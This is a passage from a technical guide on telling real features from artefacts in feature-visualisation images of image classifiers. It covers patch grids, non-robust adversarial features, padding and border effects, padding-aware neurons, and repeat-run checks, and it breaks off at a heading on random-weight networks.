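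A total variation penalty discourages seams between patches. Random shifts should also help, but only if they range over about a whole patch. Shifts of up to two pixels work well against a checkerboard but barely move a seam relative to a 16-pixel patch. To check where a grid comes from, one can repeat the run on a version of the model with 32-pixel patches. The spacing should double if the grid follows the patches, but stay the same if it is something the unit responds to, such as a tiled floor.

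### Repeated fragments

Many class images repeat pieces of the object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, mention several ostrich heads without bodies, and eyes without faces. Their explanation is that each optimisation step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. Objectives that average over all positions reward every extra copy.

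Centre-biased regularisation produces far fewer repeated copies of an object, though it doesn't guarantee a single one. Very heavy smoothing tends to leave one blurry object in the middle of the image, so the procedure starts that way, then sharpens the image while updating pixels near the centre more often than those near the edge. This also imposes the composition of a typical ImageNet photograph and gives context near the edges less chance to develop. A lone ostrich on a plain background from this method is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the surroundings.

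The repeated fragment may well be a real feature even if the number of copies is not. To check whether the number matters, one can compare the logits for photographs with one ostrich and with several. Repeated fragments can also show an object's usual context instead of the object. In one run for the class "reel", Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a fish on grass, and the optimisation added more fish instead of a fishing reel. Fish therefore probably raise the "reel" logit, although the starting photograph clearly influenced the result.

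### Several appearances in one image

A class often covers things that look different. Bell peppers may be red or green, and a photograph of a grocery store may show its front or its shelves. When optimisation starts from random noise, different parts of the image can develop towards different appearances, producing odd mixtures of colours, scales and viewpoints.

Nguyen and colleagues make a separate image for each appearance by choosing the starting image carefully:

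1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress these activations to two numbers per photograph, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre.
5. Start an ordinary optimisation run from each average.

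For "bell pepper", this gives images of a single red pepper on white, green peppers on the plant, and several others. The colours look more natural than in earlier work. But the averages bring in the general colour layout of the training photographs, so a blue background for a fishing reel may come from the starting image and not be evidence of what the logit responds to.

The method can also miss some of the ways an object can look. When Nguyen and colleagues started the search from an image of a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper. The network may never have associated stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to produce. The user also has to choose the number of clusters.

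Some mixtures of objects in a visualisation are real features. One hidden neuron's image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that excited the neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The neuron may respond to anything underwater. Two other visualisation methods did not settle whether such neurons combine several concepts. This can be tested by comparing the neuron's responses to turtles alone, divers alone, and both together. If each alone excites the neuron about as much as both together, the cross between them is an artefact, though the neuron does respond to each.

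### Whether the noise is an artefact at all

Olah and colleagues describe high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, "finding ways to activate neurons that don't occur in real life". On this view, suppressing these patterns loses nothing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people can't perceive but that predict the class. Classifiers learn them because training rewards anything predictive. If they are right, priors that make explanations look meaningful to people would hide part of what the classifier uses.

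Their definition is for two classes, with the label *y* equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) over photographs is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary changes each photograph in whichever allowed way lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For instance, if y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an imperceptible change to any photograph can lower it by 0.5, the feature is useful on ordinary photographs, but an attack can bring the average down to −0.2, which makes the feature misleading.

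Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong target class for every training photograph.
3. Change the photograph slightly, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. To a person it looks the same as before.
4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

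One version used random targets, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label. The other used a fixed rule to choose the target from the true class, so all the pictures of one class were labelled as the same other class. A network that learned the visible content would then get nearly every test photograph wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
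|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. The fixed-rule result is the most impressive because the visible content worked against the right answer. The tiny changes must contain something that also occurs in unaltered photographs, and the new classifier must have learned it.

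The experiment doesn't show that the static in any particular class image is of this kind. It made small changes to photographs, whereas a class image starts from noise and can change much more.

### Replies and later experiments

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, along with the original team's replies. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had both been sceptical, replicated the experiment. Goh checked whether visible features might have leaked into the changes, and found a small effect with random targets and no evidence of one with the fixed rule. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real photographs from another model's mistakes, so learning from wrong labels is a broader phenomenon. This doesn't undo the original result, because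 in the fixed-rule version the useful information had to come through the imperceptible changes.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other imperceptible changes carry no such information. He looked for changes that fool one network but leave the answers of ten separately trained networks correct. These attacks worked on a new network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for standard attacks. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network learned the visible content with the wrong labels, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, against 23.7% with standard attacks.

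Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. The trained network changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01, because it had memorised the wrong labels. In reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

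Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts and recorded how much each attack changed the copies' average output. They divided that change by the usual difference between photographs of the two classes concerned. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the class had changed. A value near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

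The mix depends on the size of the change. When each pixel value could move by at most 1/255 of its range, about 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Larger attacks mostly used patterns that the copies had also learned. An unconstrained class image involves far larger changes, so its static may be more like the patterns Ilyas and colleagues described than like Nakkiran's bugs, though this is an extrapolation from small photographs.

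They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to attacked photographs. Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95% of the time, but attacks designed not to transfer produced it 4% of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct answer. Random transformations during optimisation, such as jitter and rotation, may therefore filter out bugs while leaving many non-robust features. If so, static deserves more attention when it survives heavy jitter.

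A useful non-robust pattern may still make sense to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many such features respond to small, predictive parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural image features, since a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. That is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. Their definition is the relevant one for reading a class image, because a classifier can depend on a pattern that is useless for any other task.

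### Cleaner images from adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks learn from photographs altered to fool them, so static that exploits small changes should lose most of its effect on them. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained ResNet50 with a normally trained one. They maximised single units in the last hidden layer by gradient ascent without regularisation. The adversarially trained network produced recognisable patterns, and the test photographs that most activated those units showed the same concepts. The normally trained network produced images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image.

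*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) makes the same comparison between robust and ordinary networks, using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. It reports that images with large adversarial changes resemble the target class when the network is robust, and noisy versions of the original image when it is ordinary.

Engstrom and colleagues' two networks had the same architecture, including strides, and the optimisation was the same. Neither can fully explain the static by itself, so much of it must depend on the learned weights, which counts against treating all static as a by-product of the optimisation. The comparison doesn't show whether the static reflects bugs or useful features, because adversarial training suppresses both. Crawford and colleagues found that small attacks succeeded much less often on their adversarially trained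 network, and that a change had to be about four times as large to alter the features its copies shared.

*Feature Purification* (2020) offers another explanation, that ordinary training accumulates "dense mixtures" in the weights, which look meaningless when visualised, and that adversarial training removes them. As with any retrained network, a clean visualisation of the adversarially trained network doesn't show what the ordinarily trained one uses.

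Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, would give a clearer comparison. It trains a network to keep working when its weights change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of bugs among the smallest attacks from 64% to 28%, but left the shared features as fragile as before. Static in class images should therefore weaken in a network trained this way if it comes mainly from bugs, and largely remain if it comes from non-robust features.

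### The case for a theory of artefacts

According to an argument from the philosophy of science, some patterns are neither real nor random noise, but arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, as lens flare does. They are systematic and can even be informative, but they mislead anyone who doesn't know where they come from. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Once people understood this Doppler effect, they could use it to measure speed.

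By this argument, research on neural networks needs a theory of artefacts that classifies the patterns networks respond to, establishes which architectures and settings produce each kind, and shows when a pattern is safe to use. For example, researchers can predict a checkerboard's spacing from its cause, which also suggests a remedy, but they cannot yet do the same for most static.

"Artefact" has a wider meaning here than in other writing about these images. A pattern created by a network's processing could still predict the class and affect how the network responds to photographs, which would make it a real feature for someone studying that network. Whether to rely on the pattern is a separate decision, since a doctor may not want a diagnosis to depend on a pattern that nobody can explain, even if it predicts accurately.

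### What would decide a given case

If the class image for "golden retriever" is covered in static, one can test whether the static affects the classifier by extracting it, adding it faintly to photographs of other things, and measuring the golden retriever logit. As a control, one can add the same static with its pixels shuffled, which keeps its strength but no longer follows the gradient. One can then repeat the test on networks trained from other random starts, and also measure the logit on photographs of golden retrievers with the fine detail removed.

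| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The static raises the logit no more than the shuffled version does | It works only in the generated image and is an artefact |
| It raises the logit in this network but not in retrained ones | A bug in this network, relevant mainly to attackers |
| It also raises the logit in retrained networks, but removing fine detail from photographs changes little | A shared weakness that ordinary photographs rarely trigger |
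| It raises the logit in retrained networks, and removing the detail lowers it | Probably a non-robust feature, which a smoother picture would hide |

At least one of the retrained networks should have a different architecture. Networks with the same strides are unevenly sensitive to pixels in the same way, so a checkerboard might transfer between them even if it isn't a feature of the photographs. The removal test also needs a control, because any blurred photograph differs from the training data. Removing equally strong detail at other frequencies would help to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of losing the detail being tested.

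Vision transformers probably don't rely on most of the high-frequency static in their class images. Fel and colleagues found far more high-frequency energy in these images than in ImageNet photographs, but Ghiasi and colleagues report that the networks classify photographs well even with high-frequency content removed. That result is an average and could hide exceptions, so a class such as "window screen", where fine detail is the object, would need its own test.

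## Recognising effects of the image border

Static and checkerboards usually cover the whole image. Other patterns stay near its edge, such as a dark or bright rim, a thin line parallel to one side, or corners that look different from the rest. These are harder to judge because convolutional networks process the border differently from the interior. A rim may reflect something that affects every photograph the network classifies, or it may only be a by-product of the optimisation.

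### Why added zeros look like an edge

When a filter with the weights −1, 0.5 and 0.5 slides along a row of pixels that all have the value 1, the output is 0 wherever the whole filter lies on the row, because the weights add up to 0. Zero padding adds a zero at each end of the row. At the left end, the weight −1 falls on the added zero, and the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. At the right end, one of the 0.5 weights falls on the added zero, and the output is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Reflect padding fills the added positions with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, which are all ones here, so the output stays 0 at both ends.

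| | Left end | Inside | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reflect padding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row has the same brightness throughout, but with zero padding the filter responds as if there were an edge at each end. In the first layer, the size of this effect depends on image preprocessing. Many classifiers receive photographs with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents a medium grey and the padding acts like a grey frame. In later layers the zeros tend to stand out more, because each layer adds constants to its outputs, so even a blank picture produces nonzero values.

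An optimiser can exploit this. Suppose the objective is the sum of the filter's outputs *y* over a row of *n* pixels. A pixel in the interior contributes to three outputs, with weights −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and these cancel. The first and last pixels each miss one output, so with zero padding the sum reduces to

Σ y_i = x_n − 0.5x_1.

The gradient is 1 for the last pixel, −0.5 for the first and 0 for all the others. Gradient ascent therefore brightens the right end, darkens the left end half as fast and changes nothing else. If the same filter runs along every row of an image, a bright line appears down the right side and a dark line down the left. Someone who saw this image might conclude that the filter detects frames, when it detects changes in brightness.

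Reflect padding doesn't completely remove the incentive. The sum becomes x_n + 0.5x_{n−1} − x_2 − 0.5x_1, which is 0 for a uniform row, but the optimiser can still raise it by brightening the last two pixels and darkening the first two. Only circular padding, which continues the row with pixels from its opposite end, makes the sum 0 for every row.

### From a thin line to the middle of the image

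Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, found border effects of this kind in a traffic-light detector. They fed it an image of zeros and averaged each layer's feature maps over all the filters. The first layer's average was constant, because the padding was also zeros and so made no edge. In the second layer, a border one pixel wide had lower values on the left and higher ones on the other three sides. The border grew wider and more varied with each layer, and by about the eighth layer, lines parallel to the sides were spreading inwards. Similar lines appeared in the average feature maps for real road scenes, although nothing in the scenes resembled them.

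The lines may be useful to a network. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Cylin-Painting*, trained networks to extend photographs into panoramas and saw vertical and horizontal lines grow inwards until they crossed in a dense grid. Circular padding at the left and right sides removed the vertical lines but also made the panoramas disordered. Liao and colleagues concluded that the lines had carried information about position, and the panoramas improved when they supplied that information separately. *Identity Crisis* (2019) describes an even more direct use of the border, in a 20-layer convolutional network that outputs the digit 7 whatever the input. The network seems to start from the padding effects at the boundary and build the digit inwards.

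Ordinary classifiers contain information about position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze a trained classifier and trained one small convolutional layer on its feature maps to output the same map for every image, for instance one that rises steadily from left to right. This is possible only if the features depend on position. The correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.74 with features from VGG16, 0.93 with features from the much deeper ResNet-152, and 0.01 with raw pixels. Entirely black images gave similar results (0.75 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152), so the information can't have come from the content of the photographs. VGG16's last stage contained far more position information than its first, which is consistent with lines spreading inwards.

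Islam and colleagues then trained small classifiers with different kinds of padding and repeated the measurement. Zero padding gave a correlation of 0.41, circular padding 0.30, reflect padding 0.21 and no padding 0.20. They suggest that circular padding gave the second-highest correlation because pixels from opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, which leaves an abrupt change at the border.

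### A blind spot for traffic lights

Alsallakh and colleagues had started by asking why the detector found a small but clearly visible traffic light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved and the light had shifted slightly in the picture. The detector missed the light because the line patterns in a horizontal band near the top of the image raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". In one scene, a light inside the band scored only 7%, far below the detection threshold. Moving the whole picture up or down restored a high score.

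To check this explanation, they placed a traffic light at one position after another on otherwise plain images. The detector missed it exactly where the band was. With mirror padding, which is like reflect padding but also repeats the outermost pixels, the scores became nearly constant across the image. Retraining the detector with mirror padding raised its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 49.58% to 57%.

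This is strong evidence that padding can change a model's output on photographs. But the detector makes a separate prediction at each position, so a local disturbance can hide a small object completely. An image classifier makes one prediction from the whole picture, and Alsallakh and colleagues expect padding to affect it less because the objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly away from the edges.

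Border effects can still matter after averaging over positions. For an image 224 pixels wide, ResNet50's last feature maps have only 7 × 7 positions, and 24 of these 49 lie on the border. Nearly half of the values that the network averages before computing the logits therefore come from positions where the padding has a direct effect.

### Uneven padding at 224 pixels

Padding often affects some sides more than others. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, with one zero added at each end of the row. On a row of four pixels, it covers (0, x₁, x₂) and then (x₂, x₃, x₄). There is no room for another step, so the zero on the right never enters the calculation. On a row of five pixels, the filter also reaches (x₄, x₅, 0), and both zeros count. In general, a layer uses the padding evenly if

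w = s(w′ − 1) + k − 2p,

where *w* and *w′* are the widths of its input and output, *s* is the stride, *k* is the filter's width and *p* is the number of zeros on each side.

A ResNet roughly halves the width five times. All five steps satisfy the condition only if the image is 32*a* + 1 pixels wide for some whole number *a*. A width of 225 (32 × 7 + 1) satisfies it. The standard width of 224 does not satisfy it at any step, so the network uses the zeros at the top and left but not those at the bottom and right.

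Uneven padding also affects the learned weights. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the 3 × 3 filters in each layer of several ResNets trained at 224 pixels, and some of the averages near the downsampling layers were clearly lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels made them much more symmetric. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, a later workshop paper by Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, explains the asymmetry as an adaptation to the extra zeros at the top and left, unrelated to the content of the photographs.

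Classifiers trained at the even size were also slightly more accurate. The larger images contained no new information, because the extra pixels had a constant value and went on a randomly chosen side. ResNet50's accuracy nevertheless rose from 75.65% to 76.01%, and four other networks gained between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs could explain any one of these gains but are less likely to explain all five.

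A rim in a ResNet's class image may therefore look different at the top and left than at the bottom and right. This difference would be a useful clue to the rim's cause, since random shifts and rotations normally affect all four sides equally. Generating the image at 225 pixels doesn't remove the asymmetry from a network trained at 224, because its weights are still lopsided. VGG networks avoid the problem at 224 pixels because they shrink their feature maps with unpadded windows two pixels wide.

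### Padding-aware neurons

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for the individual filters that detect padding. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Their test goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of photographs through the network and record the filter's activations in the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and centre of its feature map.
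2. Compare the activations on each side with those in the centre.
3. Keep only the highest or lowest activations in the centre, as many as there are on one side, and compare again.
4. Call the filter padding-aware if both comparisons give a high value, set at 0.5 in most of their experiments.

The third step excludes ordinary edge detectors. They pass the first comparison easily because they respond to the jump at the border and most of the centre contains no edges. One filter in ResNet50 scored 0.53 for the top border in the first comparison and 0 in the second. It responded to the border, but no more strongly than to edges within the photographs. The step assumes that the centre contains at least as many edges as there are positions along one side, which is less certain in deep layers with small feature maps.

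| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

The counts depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.4 raises ResNet50's count from 81 to 193. The test also misses filters that receive information about the border from earlier layers. One filter in ResNet50 responds along the second row from the top, where its own window doesn't touch the added zeros, and this response disappears when reflect padding replaces the zeros.

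To find out whether the 81 filters matter for classification, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only these filters in ResNet50 to reflect padding. For each class, they then divided the modified network's average probability on the ImageNet validation photographs by the original network's, and called this ratio the odds. It was 0.91 for "drum" and 1.10 for "cheetah", so the original network apparently treats the border as evidence for drums and against cheetahs. The average probability fell by about 7% or more for at least 25 classes, none of them animals. It rose by a similar amount for twelve classes, all of them animals except "sliding door". Perhaps photographers frame animals more carefully and so keep them away from the edge, but nobody tested this.

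As a control, they switched an equal number of randomly chosen filters that were not padding-aware, with the same distribution over layers. Most classes barely changed, so the effect depends on which 2% of the filters are switched. This doesn't show that the network benefits from detecting the border, because a change of padding disrupts padding-aware filters the most.

Among the 5,000 photographs whose logits changed most, only 67 received a different label, so padding-aware filters shift many probabilities slightly but rarely change the classification. An optimiser that maximises a logit can still exploit this small effect, because it keeps any change that raises the logit.

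### Whether to remove border effects from an analysis

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found padding effects while studying a network that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex from video. They arranged the network's units on a map so that units with similar responses were close together. In the convolutional layers, one arm of the map consisted of units that responded strongly to every stimulus, unlike anything in the mouse's retina. The strong activity came from padding at the edges of the feature maps. When they sampled units only from the central regions, the arm disappeared, as did a rise in activity that had occurred for all the stimuli.

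Bertram and colleagues nevertheless kept the border units in their main analysis. They argue that padding effects are part of the network's normal operation, so leaving these units out would misrepresent what happens inside it. This is a good argument when describing the network's internal workings, but a weaker one when explaining what the predictions depend on, because later parts of this network filter the effects out and the final stage uses only central positions. A hidden unit can therefore respond to the border with little or no effect on the output, so a rim in its visualisation is not evidence that the class logits depend on the border.

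### Where a rim in a generated image can come from

These studies measured feature maps, or outputs on photographs and simple test images. None of them examined images made by feature visualisation, so the claim that padding produces rims there is an inference. It is plausible because the optimiser follows the gradient of the same calculations. The nearest direct evidence is the 16-pixel padding that the 2017 recipe uses against edge artefacts. *Feature Visualization* doesn't describe these artefacts or state whether the network or the optimisation run caused them.

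If a unit responds to the border, the optimiser may draw whatever strengthens that response, as it did with the three-weight filter, and may even draw a false border inside the picture. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a row or column of zeros anywhere in an image activates padding-aware filters, so a straight line across the middle of a canvas could have the same cause as a rim around the edge.

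A rim can also form because the outermost pixels receive weaker gradients. Alsallakh and colleagues measured this by setting all the weights in a network to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel to the output. With two layers of filters three pixels wide, the first pixel in a row has 5 paths, the second has 8, and those further in have 9. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 25 paths and an interior pixel has 81. The differences grow quickly with more layers. Actual weights vary, but pixels at the edge generally change more slowly during optimisation, so some of the starting grey or noise may remain there as a rim, which is an artefact because it is left over from the starting image.

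When an image is built in the Fourier basis, each wave fits into the canvas a whole number of times, so a pattern cut off at the right edge continues at the left. An eye split between opposite edges is probably a result of this wrapping.

A learned image prior may treat the border differently too. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) analyses models that assemble pictures from patches resembling their training data. Zero padding marks the patches that touch the border, and the model fills them only with material from matching positions in the training images. If many of the training photographs had dark corners, a prior of this kind could add dark corners to a class image regardless of what the classifier responded to.

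### A procedure for border patterns

Five tests can help distinguish between these explanations. The first three concern the picture, the fourth concerns the network's padding, and the fifth uses natural images.

| Test | Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the image again on a larger canvas | The rim moves out with the edge and keeps its width in pixels | It depends on the border, through either the padding or the run |
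| | The line stays around the object | It is part of the content, such as a picture frame |
| Crop the rim, fill the gap with a continuation of the picture and measure the response | The response doesn't fall | The rim is left over from the run |
| | The response falls | The unit responds to the rim in this image |
| Shift the rim away from the edge, inside a larger canvas | The response falls as much as it did without the rim | The rim works only next to the padding |
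| | The response stays high | The unit responds to the rim as a pattern |
| Switch the network to reflect padding and generate the image again | The rim disappears | Zero padding probably caused it |
| | The rim remains | The test doesn't settle the matter |
| Compare the unit's activations at the border and centre of natural images | The border stands out | The unit responds to the border of photographs |
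| | The border doesn't stand out | A rim that works only next to the padding is probably an artefact |

**Enlarging the canvas.** The new canvas width should relate to the network's strides in the same way as the old one. For a ResNet trained at 224 pixels, 320 is a reasonable choice because both are multiples of 32 and leave the same sides unpadded. One should also check that the network still classifies photographs well at the new size. *Mind the Pool* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues) shows that convolutional networks can overfit to their input size and lose significant accuracy at some other sizes.

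A larger canvas also reduces the share of feature-map positions that lie on the border. In ResNet50's last feature maps, 36% of the 10 × 10 positions are on the border at 320 pixels, compared with 49% at 224 pixels. The rim in a class image may therefore become fainter simply because the border contributes less to the average.

Cropping can remove border effects if the strip removed is wide enough. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing of 2D* (2025) compares ways of padding a network that sharpens images in separate tiles. Cropping the output reduced the differences in error between the methods, and cropping five pixels left no visible seams between the tiles. Classifiers are usually much deeper, so their border effects may reach further. Cropping a finished class image also does not remove any interior content that the border influenced during optimisation.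 Generating a larger image and cropping that is safer.

It is better to fill the gap left by the crop with a mirrored or blurred continuation of the picture than with zeros, which would recreate the border that the test is meant to remove. Islam and colleagues trained networks that had no padding to classify small photographs pasted at random positions on a large canvas. On the largest canvas, accuracy was 78.8% with black surroundings and 24.9% with white ones. Black had the value 0 in their setup, so it served the same purpose as zero padding.

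Shifting an image also has effects unrelated to the rim. In *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025), a small classifier kept its prediction after a one-pixel shift in only 85% of cases. The gaps left by the shifts were filled with zeros, and the failures were concentrated among diagonal shifts, which is consistent with a border effect. But pooling can also make a network sensitive to shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that sensitivity to shifts follows a periodic pattern, even in networks modified to tolerate them. Moving the image by a multiple of the network's total stride, which is 32 pixels for ResNet50, keeps it aligned with the pooling windows. Applying the same shifts to ordinary photographs shows how large a change to expect without a rim.

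Switching a network from zero padding to reflect padding may disturb much more than the rim, because the network has never processed reflected borders. Changing the padding only for the padding-aware filters limits this disruption, and changing it for a random set of other filters provides a control. If the rim remains after the switch, padding could still be the cause, because the optimiser can also increase its objective at the edges under reflect padding.

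Retraining with another kind of padding may not give a network that ignores the border. *Unveiling The Mask of Position Information Pattern* (2023) argues that the position pattern associated with padding arises mainly during training and depends less on the padding scheme. This is hard to reconcile with the large differences between schemes that Islam and colleagues measured, though the two studies measured different things. A retrained network's class image also can't show why the original network's image had a rim.

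**Testing natural images.** One can apply the test for padding-aware neurons directly to a hidden channel. A class logit has no feature map, so one has to switch the padding-aware filters to reflection padding and measure how much the logit changes on photographs.

Photographs differ between border and centre, so a unit can appear to respond to padding when it doesn't. The average ImageNet photograph, for example, differs in brightness between top and bottom. A unit that detects sky would respond more in the top row even if the network had no padding. Random crops reduce this problem because their borders fall in what was the photograph's interior. Images of random noise avoid it, though they may not activate a deep unit.

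A positive result shows that the unit responds to the border, but not necessarily to this particular rim. By definition, the rim is a real feature only if adding it to photographs changes the unit's response. A unit might detect the padding in every photograph but respond no differently when the outer ten pixels are darkened. The dark rim would then be an artefact, even though the unit's sensitivity to the border is real.

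## Checking the generated image: repeat runs, untrained networks and internal activations

Testing a suspected feature on photographs means collecting and editing them, which takes much longer than generating another image. Some quicker checks need only the network, the optimisation code and a set of ordinary photographs. They can show that a pattern was an accident of one run, that it does not depend on training, or that the network processes the generated image differently from photographs. A pattern that passes every check may still be an artefact, so the checks are mainly useful for ruling out patterns before the slower tests.

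### New random starts

The random seed, which fixes the starting noise and the random transformations, is the easiest thing to change. Repeating the run with new seeds shows how much the result varies without a diversity term pushing the images apart. If grass appears behind the dog in only one of five runs, it may be due only to that run's starting noise.

A few runs are better at confirming a common pattern than at ruling out a rare one. A pattern that turns up by accident in 30% of runs will appear in all of five runs only about 0.2% of the time. But if a unit responds to something that shows up in only 20% of runs, five runs will miss it one time in three. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

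*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* uses repeated runs to check images from a model that predicts human brain activity from video, not a classifier. The researchers ran five seeds for each of seven brain regions, with identical settings. All five images for the face-selective region contained facial features such as eyes and jaw outlines, in different arrangements. A repeatable pattern can still be hard to interpret. All five images for a region that responds to places contained parallel straight lines, the most consistent result for any region, but the paper does not identify the lines as scenes or buildings.

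The settings were the same for every region, so they can't be the reason one region gave faces and another gave lines. The same comparison works for a classifier. If every class image has dark corners, the corners probably come from the procedure or from something all the logits share. If grass appears for "golden retriever" but not for "laptop", it depends on the class, though a learned prior could still have added it along with the dog.

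In the brain-response study, the face-region run with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing a representative image from several runs by eye. That is fine for an illustration but bad for evidence. The researchers already knew that the region responds more strongly to faces, and in their main figure they replaced one of its five images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. Someone who picks the clearest dog for a class image may likewise discard the runs that produced mostly grass. It is safer to show every run with its response and count how many contain the pattern.

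Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same image, either. The study used low-precision arithmetic on a graphics card, and small rounding differences made runs with the same seed diverge. The images were still face-like, but their details differed.

### Changed constraints

A checkerboard caused by strides can appear with every seed, so ruling out an artefact of the procedure requires changing more than the seed.

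*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports such a test on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. When the researchers varied the weight decay and the other regularisation, the class images stayed broadly stable and easy to match to their classes. This suggests that the overall content of the images is reliable. But all the runs used variants of one method, and an image can stay recognisable as a dog even if the grass behind it appears in only some runs.

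The brain-response study made larger changes. When the researchers allowed colour in the face-region images, a pink and teal tint and a fine texture appeared over the face. The predicted response was almost the same, at 0.343 in colour and 0.339 in greyscale, so the texture is not necessary for a strong response. It may still contribute to the response in the colour image, perhaps in place of the cleaner facial features that contribute in the greyscale one.

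In another test, starting the optimisation at low resolution and adding finer detail in stages raised the ratio of the face region's response to the other regions' average response from 3.59 to 13.33. Two images that both strongly excite the target can differ greatly in what else they excite, which is one reason to record more than the target's response.

A sensible way to test a class image is to generate it from five seeds under each of three quite different procedures, such as the Fourier basis, plain pixels with a total variation penalty, and MACO. Someone who doesn't know which procedure produced each image then records which ones contain a feature such as grass. If at least four of the five images from every procedure contain grass, it probably doesn't come from any one constraint. If all five from one procedure contain it and none from the others do, that procedure either creates the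 grass or is the only one that allows it to appear, and the images alone aren't enough to determine which.

Agreement across all these runs can still mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by sabotaging a ResNet50. They changed the output of each of the 512 units in one layer from *y* to

y + ReLU(c − t),

where *c* is the response of an added filter and the threshold *t* is so high that the new term is zero on photographs. The network's accuracy did not change at all. But feature visualisation drives activations far beyond the range that photographs reach, so the new term switches on during the run and takes over the picture. All 512 units produced nearly identical images. Starting from a photograph instead of noise made no difference.

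Sabotage is presumably rare, but the weakness it exploits can also affect networks that nobody has tampered with. In the brain-response study, the optimised face produced about four times the response of a real face photograph (0.339 against 0.080). An image that excites a unit this strongly may not show what normally excites it. One can therefore add a run that stops when the response reaches the level produced by the photographs that excite the unit most. A pattern that appears only when optimisation continues past that point is weaker evidence about how the unit behaves on photographs.

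### A network with random weights

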